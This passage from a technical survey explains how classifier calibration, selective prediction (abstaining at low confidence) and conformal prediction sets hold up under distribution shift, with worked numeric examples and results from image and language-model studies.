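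Hekler and colleagues found that calibrators fitted on clean images can worsen calibration under shift. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016. But it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest severities of corruption, and three more elaborate calibrators also raised EVA's ECE there. Calibration still helped ConvNeXt on ImageNetV2, but not on the much harder ImageNet-A.

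The pattern did not extend to medical images. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four networks to classify skin lesions and then corrupted the images, ECE rose along with the error rate, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the good results on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar pictures rather than from the architecture. Hospitals therefore can't assume that a newer network will be underconfident rather than overconfident on their own scans.

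### Whether calibrators specialise

Like a classifier trained on one corruption, a temperature fitted to one corruption can do worse on another. In the two-feature example, the log-odds $L$ have a mean of 10 or −10, depending on the label, and a variance $v$ that depends on the noise. The calibrated log-odds are $20L/v$, so the best temperature is $v/20$. On clean data, $v = 20$. Noise of variance 4 raises $v$ to 36 when added to $x_1$ and to 276 when added to $x_2$, so the best temperatures are 1.8 and 13.8. The table shows the average confidence for each combination.

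| Temperature fitted on | Clean data (accuracy 98.7%) | Noise on $x_1$ (accuracy 95.2%) | Noise on $x_2$ (accuracy 72.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, $T = 1$ | 98.7% | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| Noise on $x_1$, $T = 1.8$ | 96.9% | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| Noise on $x_2$, $T = 13.8$ | 67% | 67% | 72.6% |

Each temperature is right for the condition it was fitted on, but the one fitted on the more harmful noise leaves confidence about 30 points too low in the other two columns. Two different shifts can still share a temperature if they give the same $v$. A calibrator with one parameter specialises in an amount of overconfidence rather than in particular features, as a classifier does.

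In *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023) tested a similar idea on real images. They measured a dataset's difficulty as the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of right ones. Without adding new images, they resampled the clean calibration set to include more or fewer of the network's mistakes. Calibration on ordinary test images was good when the calibration and test sets were similarly difficult, and worse when their difficulty was very different.

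The formula for temperature scaling shows why difficulty matters. At the best $T$, the average logit of the correct class equals the average logit that the classifier's probabilities predict:

$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \sum_i\sum_k p_{i,k}\,z_{i,k}$$

More mistakes lower the left side, so $T$ has to rise to restore the balance by spreading probability over classes with lower logits. A temperature fitted on easy data is therefore too low for hard data. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) found temperatures that were too low even for networks already adapted to the new images. Temperatures based on an estimate of accuracy on the new data were much closer to the best ones.

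One response is to make the calibration set harder. Tomani (2021), in *Post Hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, proposed altering the validation images before fitting the calibrator. Zou and colleagues compared this approach with their own, which fits one calibrator on the clean set and another on a resampled set with ten misclassified images for every correctly classified one. For a new test set, they mix the two calibrators' outputs. The weight on the clean-set calibrator is the network's average confidence on the new images divided by its average confidence on clean images, so it can be computed without labels.

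The table gives the ECE of a ResNet-152 in percent, using a calibrator that fits a smooth curve instead of a single temperature.

| Test images | Clean calibration set | Altered calibration set | Adaptive mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, "top images" version | 1.3 | 9.3 | 1.1 |
| ImageNetV2, "matched frequency" version | 4.5 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 13.1 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 19.6 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
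| ImageNet-A | 45.4 | 32.4 | 31.1 |

The altered set did best on renditions but made the ECE seven times higher on the mildest shift, which is clear evidence of specialisation. The mixture avoids most of this harm because it uses the new images to choose how much to correct. However, it depends on confidence falling under shift, and in the two-feature example confidence hardly falls. An ECE of 31% on ImageNet-A is also still very poor.

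*Robust Calibration with Multidomain Temperature Scaling* fitted a single temperature on all versions of ImageNet-C together and found that it still did not calibrate the network on individual corruptions. One temperature can suit the average difficulty of the mixture, but the mildest blur and the most severe noise need different temperatures.

Specialisation is less of a problem when two datasets need corrections in the same direction. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that language model calibrators fitted on one dataset sometimes worked better on a second dataset than calibrators fitted on the second. This happened when the second dataset had a weak bias, which made the correction hard to learn, and the first had a stronger bias in the same direction.

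A shift need not damage calibration at all. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove a condition for calibration to survive covariate shift. For each confidence level $s$, the average true probability of the class must be the same before and after the shift:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}\bigl[P(Y\mid X)\,\big|\,s\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}\bigl[P(Y\mid X)\,\big|\,s\bigr]$$

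Suppose a classifier reports 80% for two kinds of scan, one that it gets right 95% of the time and one that it gets right 65% of the time. If they are equally common, the 80% is correct. If a new hospital has three of the harder kind for every one of the easier kind, accuracy at that confidence falls to 72.5%. A classifier that reported 95% and 65% separately would stay calibrated at both hospitals. (The condition doesn't cover the noise in the two-feature example, which changes $P(Y\mid X)$.)

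Dong and colleagues turn the condition into a training penalty that uses unlabelled data from the new setting. To compute it, they estimate $P(Y\mid X)$ with an extra output layer on the same network. They train this layer on the original labels, so its estimates may also be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

### Anchoring confidence to an earlier stage of training

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that lowers confidence by different amounts for different inputs. Xie, Tang and colleagues noticed that networks were best calibrated early in training. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 reached its lowest ECE at epoch 60 of 200. After that, accuracy improved slightly, while confidence rose sharply even on images the network had been uncertain about at epoch 60.

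They save a copy of the network at that point and restart training with two extra terms. One penalises departures from the copy's predictions, $p^{\text{early}}$. The other does the same for a second set of probabilities, $q$, computed from how similar an image's features in the copy are to the average features of each class:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p_y + \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{\text{early}}\,\|\,p) + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

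This amounts to label smoothing with a different target for each image. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.2$, the target for the correct class is 99.4% when its probability is 98% in both sets, but 88.6% when it is 60% in both. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the method cut the ECE from 3.4% to 0.5%. On the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its ECE was lower than that of most alternatives at every severity.

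Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on multiple-choice questions. They measured the ECE on each of two question sets, both after training on that set and after training only on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions. Comparing the two results for each set tests specialisation directly. The figures are in percent.

| Method | ARC-Challenge, trained on it | ARC-Challenge, trained on ARC-Easy | SciQ, trained on it | SciQ, trained on ARC-Easy |
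|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 17.2 | 18.3 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Label smoothing | 15.2 | 18.7 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Early anchoring | 3.6 | 9.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Label smoothing lost its whole advantage on ARC-Challenge and about half of it on SciQ. Early anchoring kept about two thirds of its advantage on ARC-Challenge and all of it on SciQ. However, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 2.2 points lower than after standard fine-tuning. On a third set, which tests common sense rather than science, early anchoring reduced the ECE from 25.4% to 12.5%. On ARC-Easy the ECE was 1.7%, so a developer who checked calibration only on familiar questions would have expected a far smaller calibration error.

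## Abstaining when confidence is low

Selective prediction depends on how well confidence ranks predictions, so even a badly calibrated classifier can abstain well. But it also requires a confidence threshold, and a shift can make the chosen threshold wrong even if the ranking stays intact.

### Risk and coverage

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as a classifier $h$ together with a score $g$, which should be higher when $h$ is more likely to be right. For a threshold $\tau$, the output is

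$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } g(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The simplest score for deciding when to abstain is the classifier's confidence. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If a system answers 800 of 1,000 scans, sends the other 200 to a radiologist, and gets 16 of its answers wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%. Selective risk is undefined if the system answers nothing.

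Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and risk, and all the pairs together form the risk-coverage curve. To summarise the curve in one number, sort $N$ predictions from most to least confident and let $R_k$ be the error rate among the first $k$. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of these error rates:

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

An error near the top of the order adds more, because every larger group also includes it. Among ten predictions, an error adds $(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{10})/10 = 0.29$ if it comes first but only 0.01 if it comes last.

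AURC also rises when a classifier makes more mistakes, whatever their order. The excess AURC corrects for this by subtracting the lowest area possible at the same accuracy $a$. A perfect ordering puts every correct prediction before every wrong one, so its risk is zero up to a coverage of $a$ and $1 - a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. For a large number of predictions this gives

$$\text{excess AURC} = \mathrm{AURC} - \int_a^1\Bigl(1-\frac{a}{c}\Bigr)dc = \mathrm{AURC} - (1 - a + a\ln a)$$

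A perfect ordering has zero excess at any accuracy, but the excess of a random ordering depends on the accuracy $a$. A random ordering has a risk of $1-a$ at every coverage, so its excess is $-a\ln a$, which is 0.09 at 90% accuracy and 0.37 at 40%. An excess of 0.1 is therefore slightly worse than random for a classifier with 90% accuracy, but fairly good for one with 40%.

A perfect ordering may also be impossible because some inputs are ambiguous. Rabanser and Papernot list this ambiguity, called aleatoric uncertainty, as one source of the gap between real classifiers and the perfect ordering. The other sources they list are a model too simple for the task, poor ranking, small samples, imperfect training and distribution shift.

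### A perfect ranking with the wrong threshold

Suppose an engineer chose a confidence threshold of 0.90 because very few predictions above it were wrong on clean data. After a shift, the classifier makes ten predictions. The four with confidences of 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 are right, and the six with confidences of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95 are wrong. Every right prediction has a higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1 and the excess AURC is 0.

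| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| 0.93 | 70% | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| 0.96 | 40% | 0 of 4 | 0% |

The original threshold accepts all ten predictions, six of which are wrong. A threshold of 0.96 would remove every error and still answer 40% of the inputs, but finding it takes labels from the shifted data. The confidence values alone don't help, because they would look the same if all ten predictions were correct. Fixing the coverage instead of the threshold doesn't help much either. A system that always answers the 80% of inputs it is most confident about would get four of its eight answers wrong.

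The ranking often gets worse too. In the two-feature example, the system had an error rate of 25% on the inputs it answered with a 95% confidence threshold when $x_2$ was noisy. Reducing that to 5% would require a log-odds threshold of about 35, and the system would then answer only 7% of inputs. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the log-odds pass about 17. Even with the strictest confidence threshold, the system would therefore answer about 39% of inputs and get 13% of those wrong. A threshold on the logits avoids the rounding, but choosing it still requires labels.

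### Changing the order of predictions

Recalibration that keeps predictions in the same order of confidence can't improve selective prediction at a given coverage, because the system still answers the same inputs. Temperature scaling can change the order when there are more than two classes. Suppose one image has probabilities of 60% and 40% for two classes, and another has 58% for its top class and 4.2% for each of ten others. A temperature of 0.5 raises the first image's confidence to 69% and the second's to 95%, so the second now ranks above the first.

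Rabanser and Papernot tested three architectures on CIFAR-100 and found that temperature scaling clearly reduced the ECE but left the excess AURC largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks gave the largest improvement, because averaging several networks can reorder predictions. However, the gap between selective accuracy and the accuracy of a perfect ordering was wider on CIFAR-10-C and on tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital than on clean data. Part of that widening may reflect lower accuracy rather than worse ranking, since the gap for a random ordering also grows as accuracy falls, until accuracy reaches about 37%.

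Training can target the ranking directly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SURE*, combined five existing training techniques, including a penalty called the correctness ranking loss. During training, it keeps a record of how often the network has classified each image correctly. For two images with shares of correct predictions $c_i > c_j$ and confidences $s_i$ and $s_j$, the penalty is

$$\max\bigl(0,\;(c_i - c_j) - (s_i - s_j)\bigr)$$

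If the network has classified one image correctly 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, it avoids the penalty only if its confidence on the first is at least 40 percentage points higher.

On CIFAR-10-C, the combined method lowered the average AURC from 0.309 to 0.229. This drop reflects both better ranking and higher accuracy. The two effects can be separated on clean CIFAR-100 images, where the method raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 75.9% to 80.5% and lowered its AURC from 0.069 to 0.046. Subtracting the lowest AURC possible at each accuracy leaves 0.038 before and 0.025 after, so about half of the improvement came from making fewer mistakes.

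### Corrupted photographs and cloudy satellite images

Two recent studies disagree on whether confidence remains useful for abstaining under shift. Mucsányi and colleagues are optimistic, at least about large datasets, because the AUROC hardly changed on ImageNet-C while accuracy fell from 78.5% to below 25%. Averaged over all coverages, abstaining also raised accuracy more as the corruptions became more severe. There was more room for improvement, since a perfect ordering gives an average gain of $-a\ln a$ at accuracy $a$, which rises from 0.19 at 78.5% to 0.35 at 25%. But the result held when they rescaled the measure between a random and a perfect ordering.

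The vision transformer that Shin and Kim tested was similarly stable, with an AUROC of 0.878 on clean images and 0.854 on average under shift.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Accuracy*, their study of satellite and aerial images. They took eight networks pretrained on such images, seven pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one with untrained random filters. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features for each of four datasets, which had 10 to 45 classes. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five severities. The mildest cloud covered about 20% of the pixels and the most severe covered all of them.

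To test abstention, Lehmann and colleagues removed the least confident 10% of predictions and measured how much accuracy improved. The gain shrank towards zero as severity rose. Abstaining slightly reduced accuracy for the untrained network under cloud and for three of the satellite models under sensor noise. They conclude that a system can't avoid confident errors by abstaining when confidence is low.

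Much of the decline in the gain occurs because the largest possible gain shrinks as accuracy falls. Removing 10% of predictions, all of them wrong, raises accuracy from $a$ to $a/0.9$, a gain of $a/9$. Average accuracy under the most severe cloud was 15%, so even a perfect ordering could have gained only 1.7 points. The excess AURC is more informative, but only when compared with its value for a random order at the same accuracy. The table shows this comparison, using the formulas above for the largest possible gain and the random order.

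| Condition | Accuracy | Largest possible gain from removing 10% | Excess AURC, random order | Excess AURC, measured | Measured as a share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.146 | 0.038 | 26% |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.367 | 0.187 | 51% |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.285 | 0.201 | 71% |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 47% | 5.2 points | 0.355 | 0.148 | 42% |

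These shares are rough and probably slightly too low, because they use accuracies averaged over networks and datasets. But the ranking clearly got worse. It was about a quarter of the way to a random order on clean images, and more than two thirds of the way under the heaviest cloud. The choice of measure therefore explains only part of the disagreement with the ImageNet results.

The training data may explain more, since Mucsányi and colleagues also saw the ranking worsen on CIFAR-10-C, and CIFAR-10, like the satellite datasets, has far fewer images and classes than ImageNet. Another difference is that only the last layer of the satellite classifiers was trained on the task.

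The shifts also differ in how close they bring the classifier to guessing. A classifier that is right on somewhat under a quarter of images with 1,000 classes is doing far better than guessing, so many of the images must have kept enough detail to identify the object. Accuracy of 15% with 10 to 45 classes is much closer to guessing, which would give about 7% on average over the four datasets. When a classifier is guessing, no confidence score can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If thick cloud hides the ground in every image, the classifier should abstain on nearly all of them, and a test that removes only 10% can't show whether its confidence would support that.

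Abstaining when confidence is low would not work in this case. Under the heaviest cloud, the average ECE was about 0.50, and nearly all the networks were overconfident. With an accuracy of 15%, that implies an average confidence of around 65%. None of these experiments varies the training data, type of shift or training method separately, so the contribution of each is unknown. An engineer can't assume that the stable ranking on ImageNet-C will carry over to a smaller, more specialised dataset.

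### Attempts to repair the satellite classifiers

The satellite models' calibration on clean images did not predict how poorly calibrated they would be under cloud. On clean images, networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 0.034, against 0.038 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Under cloud of severity 3, these averages rose to 0.40 and 0.24. The ranking of the 16 networks by ECE on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking at that level of cloud (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.07). Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE on clean images (0.064) but the lowest under cloud (0.09).

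Lehmann and colleagues looked for the cause in the networks' features. Cloud, noise and blur changed the satellite models' features less than those of the other networks, and the satellite models' confidence responded less to the changes that did occur. These models also made more errors that a confidence threshold would miss. About 14% of their predictions were wrong, had over 90% confidence and came from images whose features had moved further than the median, compared with 6% for the other networks. The evidence that stable features cause these errors is only a correlation, and one satellite model, Panopticon, had stable features but made the fewest such errors.

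They tried three repairs:

- **Temperature scaling**, fitted on 400 clean images, hardly changed the satellite models' average ECE under cloud of severity 3, and the other networks' average rose only from 0.241 to 0.251. These averages hide larger changes in both directions. One satellite model, Prithvi, improved by 0.066, while Swin-Tiny got worse by 0.069. Swin-Tiny may have been underconfident on clean images, like the networks that Hekler and colleagues tested.

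- **Ensembles** of five linear classifiers helped some networks a great deal and harmed others. Under the heaviest cloud, the ECE of one model fell by 0.182, but Prithvi's rose by 0.027. All five members used the same frozen features, so they could not disagree about information that those features had lost.

- **A Gaussian-process head** roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud at similar accuracy. But it raised the ECE on clean images from about 0.036 to 0.108, or three times as much. It also took more work to set up, since the first version gave unstable results for several networks.

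The Gaussian-process head has the same trade-off as the texture-fitted calibrators that Roschewitz and colleagues tested. Lower confidence could make a fixed threshold safer, but the system would also abstain more often on clear images.

### Confident errors in language models

Confident errors can limit abstention even without a deliberate shift. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general-knowledge and medical questions. One of their scores was semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning:

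1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

If ten answers are grouped by meaning into sets of five, three and two, the entropy is 1.49 bits. If all ten have the same meaning, the entropy is zero, whether or not the answer is correct. With the model Qwen3 4B, entropy was near zero for many questions from the trivia set TriviaQA, including some it answered correctly and some it answered incorrectly.

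Wrong answers with zero entropy limit how far abstaining can reduce the selective risk. Suppose 40 of 100 questions have an entropy of zero and the model answers six of those 40 incorrectly. Even the strictest threshold on entropy accepts all 40, so the lowest achievable error rate is 15%. A developer who needs 5% would have to make the model abstain on every question.

Phillips and colleagues added a second score from a correctness probe, a logistic regression that uses the model's internal representation of a question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The probe is trained on questions whose answers have already been marked. In the example, if the probe puts five of the six errors in the lower half of the 40 tied questions, the system can answer the upper half with one error in 20, which meets the 5% target at 20% coverage.

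Neither score was better for every model. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.34 to 0.54, so each contained information that the other lacked. A second logistic regression combined them. Averaged over the four models, this combination improved both the ranking and the excess AURC in most cases.

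The benefit was clearest at strict limits. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, the entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate below 15% without abstaining on almost everything. Thresholds that the researchers tuned for a low error rate on one set of questions gave a much higher one on the test questions. The combined scores came closer to the intended rates. Phillips and colleagues measure this with the target calibration error, the average difference between the error rate $\alpha$ that a threshold is meant to achieve and the rate $R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)$ that it does achieve:

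$$\mathrm{TCE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\bigl[\,|R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)-\alpha|\,\bigr]$$

A threshold meant to give a 5% error rate that actually gives 12% contributes a gap of 7 points to the average, which is taken over targets from 5% to 30%. AUROC doesn't measure this gap because it covers the whole ranking, whereas meeting a strict target depends on the few errors among the most confident predictions.

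On MedicalQA, the hardest set of questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably reduce the target calibration error. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when the model is often wrong. They trained the combination on the same examples as the probe, which makes the results slightly optimistic. The study used questions with short answers and four models that are small by current standards. Larger models may make fewer or different confident errors. The probe is itself a classifier trained on labelled examples, so a shift could weaken it too.

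### Distance from the training data

For image classifiers, the obvious second score is distance from the training data, since confidence doesn't reflect unusual features that leave the class probabilities unchanged. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tested whether such a distance improves abstention. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 92.9% accuracy, leaving 708 errors among 10,000 test images. He then rescaled each feature to the same spread, measured the distance from an image's features to the average features of its predicted class, and combined that distance with confidence and entropy in a logistic regression.

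The table shows how many errors each score let through at three levels of coverage.

| Score | AUROC | Errors at 50% coverage | Errors at 80% coverage | Errors at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.923 | 8 | 98 | 283 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 98 | 281 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 269 | 461 |
| All three combined | 0.881 | 34 | 171 | 286 |

Distance ranked predictions less well than confidence, and combining the two was worse than using confidence alone. The harm was greatest among the most trusted predictions, where the combined score accepted four times as many errors as confidence alone. The loss in AUROC was far larger than chance variation between test images could explain. With 250 labelled images, Gogulapati could certify a threshold with an error limit of 5% for confidence, but not for either score that used distance.

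The way confidence and distance were combined may be part of the cause. The network's confidence averaged 98.1%, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Confidences of 99% and 99.99% are therefore only 0.13 standard deviations apart, although a calibrated classifier would be wrong 100 times as often at 99%. A difference of one standard deviation in distance can easily outweigh this gap and reorder the most confident predictions. Gogulapati suggested this as a hypothesis but did not test it.

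Shin and Kim's CANARY method avoids the problem by combining ranks instead of raw values, and it also measures distance differently. Its small but consistent gains don't contradict the *ShiftGuard* result, because they show that a distance can help if it is given little weight and doesn't change the order among confident predictions.

Shin and Kim also explain why the gains are small. On a vision transformer, measuring an image's distance to training images of its predicted class, instead of to all training images, raised the AUROC of distance alone by 5.6 points. That advantage shrank to about 0.2 points after they combined distance with confidence. The distance mostly measured how clearly an image belonged to its class, which confidence already reflects.

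*ShiftGuard* covers one network, trained once, and includes no test under shift. Shin and Kim's experiments fill part of that gap by including shifted images. Distances on their own did worse than confidence there too, and how well they worked depended heavily on the network. Mahalanobis distance was worse than chance for the vision transformer, but had an average AUROC of 0.807 for ConvNeXt-B, compared with 0.853 for confidence. TrustScore, which compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class, came closer at 0.836. By excess AURC, it matched or beat confidence in 130 of 385 conditions.

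The results on CIFAR-100-C are an exception. A score based on the distance from an image's features to the decision boundary had an average AUROC of 0.801 there for a ResNet-18, compared with 0.792 for confidence and 0.796 for CANARY. The three scores ranked in the same order for a second network. But on the ImageNet test sets, the distance score matched or beat confidence in only 53 of 385 conditions, and its AUROC was as much as 0.066 lower. An engineer with labelled examples of the expected shift could check which score works better. Without them, confidence is the safer choice for ranking predictions, either alone or with a small contribution from the distance score.

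## Statistical guarantees when the data change

A confidence threshold that worked on clean data does not guarantee anything about later errors. Several statistical methods provide guarantees that hold however poor the classifier is, but each assumes a particular relationship between the labelled examples and later data. A distribution shift can break that assumption.

### Prediction sets from held-out examples

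Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, outputs a set of classes instead of a single one. The set contains the true class with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, needs only a trained classifier and $n$ labelled calibration examples that were not in its training data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give these steps for an error rate $\alpha$:

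1. Score each calibration example as one minus the probability that the classifier gave its true class. A high score means a bad mistake.

2. Sort the scores and take number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ from the bottom as the threshold $\hat q$.

3. For a new input, output every class with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$.

Suppose the road-camera classifier has nine calibration images with scores of 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, and the engineer accepts an error rate of 20%. Since $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60, and the set includes every class with a probability of at least 40%.

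| Car | Truck | Bus | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | car |
| 48% | 42% | 10% | car, truck |
| 38% | 35% | 27% | empty |

For prediction sets, coverage means the share of sets that contain the true label. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples and no two scores are equal, then

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

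This probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs, so a particular calibration set can give coverage below the target. With 500 calibration examples and a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 1.3 percentage points.

### Where the proof needs exchangeability

Examples are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. If the new image's score and the nine calibration scores are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. The set contains the true class exactly when the new score is no higher than $\hat q$, which happens when it is among the eight smallest of the ten scores, so the set contains the true class with probability 8/10.

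This argument does not require the classifier to be accurate or calibrated. A bad classifier's sets still have the promised coverage, but they are less useful.

Under a shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely. In the two-feature example, a 90% coverage target on clean data gives a threshold that includes only labels with a probability of at least 98.6%. With noise of variance 4 in $x_2$, coverage falls to about 64%, while 20% of the sets contain only the wrong label and 17% are empty.

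*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports the same failure on real images. It sets thresholds on clean ImageNet photographs and tests them on ImageNet-C. The last column divides coverage by the share of sets that were not empty.

| Corruption | Severity | Coverage | Empty sets | Coverage among non-empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 84.1% | 6.3% | 90% |
| Brightness | 5 | 74.6% | 10.3% | 83% |
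| Defocus blur | 3 | 50.0% | 26.8% | 68% |
| Defocus blur | 5 | 22.9% | 49.7% | 46% |
| Contrast | 3 | 60.0% | 17.1% | 72% |
| Contrast | 5 | 5.3% | 75.7% | 22% |

An empty prediction set can be treated as an abstention. But under the most severe contrast change, more than three quarters of the non-empty sets also did not contain the true label.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows, by resampling a test set, that a change in class frequencies is enough to break the coverage guarantee, because coverage can differ between classes. If the prediction sets contain the correct label for 94% of healthy patients and 54% of sick ones, overall coverage is 90% when a tenth of the patients are sick, but 74% when half of them are.

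### Reweighting the calibration examples

Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, found a way to restore the guarantee when only the inputs change. Each calibration example counts in proportion to how much more common its input has become:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

The new input gets a weight too, and its unknown score counts as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score for which the calibration examples with scores at or below it hold at least $1-\alpha$ of the total weight.

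Suppose four of the nine road images, those with scores of 0.16, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, show fog, and fog has become three times as common relative to clear weather. For a new foggy image, the total weight is $4\times 3 + 5\times 1 + 3 = 20$, and the scores up to the threshold must have a combined weight of at least 16. The eight lowest scores have a combined weight of only 14, and all nine have 17. The threshold therefore rises from 0.60 to 0.90, and the set includes every class with a probability of at least 10%. If the classifier gives this image 84.4% for car and 11.4% for truck, the set is now "car, truck" instead of "car".

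The method needs three things:

- **The ratio $w$**, up to a constant factor. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If that classifier gives an input a probability $p$ of being new, its weight is $p/(1-p)$. This takes unlabelled data from the new setting.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of input that occurs in the new setting must have been possible in the old one.
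- **An unchanged relation** between input and label.

For label shift, the weights depend on the class instead of the input. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits that version to Podkopaev and Ramdas.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on a regression problem, predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections from five measurements. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal intervals averaged 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% with one. Reweighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with an estimated one.

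Coverage varied more from trial to trial, because unequal weights reduce the effective number of calibration examples:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

The nine road images count as about seven. With fewer foggy images, the method can have too little evidence to rule out any class. If only one of the nine had shown fog, the calibration images would hold 11 of the total weight of 14, or 79%. That is short of the required 80%, so the prediction set would have to include every class.

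*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. The methods' intervals were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Under the hardest shifts, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, the 11 methods that always gave an interval had average coverages between 40% and 75%. The twelfth, reweighted conformal prediction, gave an unlimited interval on 85% of inputs, which amounts to abstaining.

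Better weights would not have helped much. Under a milder shift where Lawal and colleagues knew the exact ratio, the method abstained on 28% of inputs with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones. It abstained because the effective sample was small. Abstaining is right when the calibration data contain nothing similar to the input, but the few answers the method gave were not always reliable. On the concrete data it answered 3% of inputs, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

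The ratio is harder to estimate for images, which have thousands of pixel values instead of five measurements. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) fixes the size of the set and reports its error rate instead, but its guarantee also requires the true ratio, which can at best be approximated on CIFAR-10-C. Estimated ratios tend to be too high where the old data have few or no examples. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) therefore caps the weights and aims for slightly higher coverage.

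Even with good weights, a guarantee that holds on average can fail for a particular calibration set. In simulations in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), median coverage was the intended 90%, but 45 to 57% of calibration sets gave less. With a more cautious threshold, coverage was at least 90% in all 500 repetitions.

### Certified thresholds for abstaining

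For selective prediction, the useful guarantee is a limit on the error rate among the inputs the classifier answers. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) notes that developers often pick a threshold with a low enough error rate on the calibration data and call the system "risk-controlled". But if the observed rate is just under the limit, there is a good chance that the true rate is above it. A certificate instead guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration data, the true error rate among accepted inputs is at most $\alpha$.

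Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, obtain certificates from an exact binomial test. If a threshold accepts $n$ labelled examples and $E$ of them are wrong, it passes when

$$\sum_{i=0}^{E}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i} \le \delta$$

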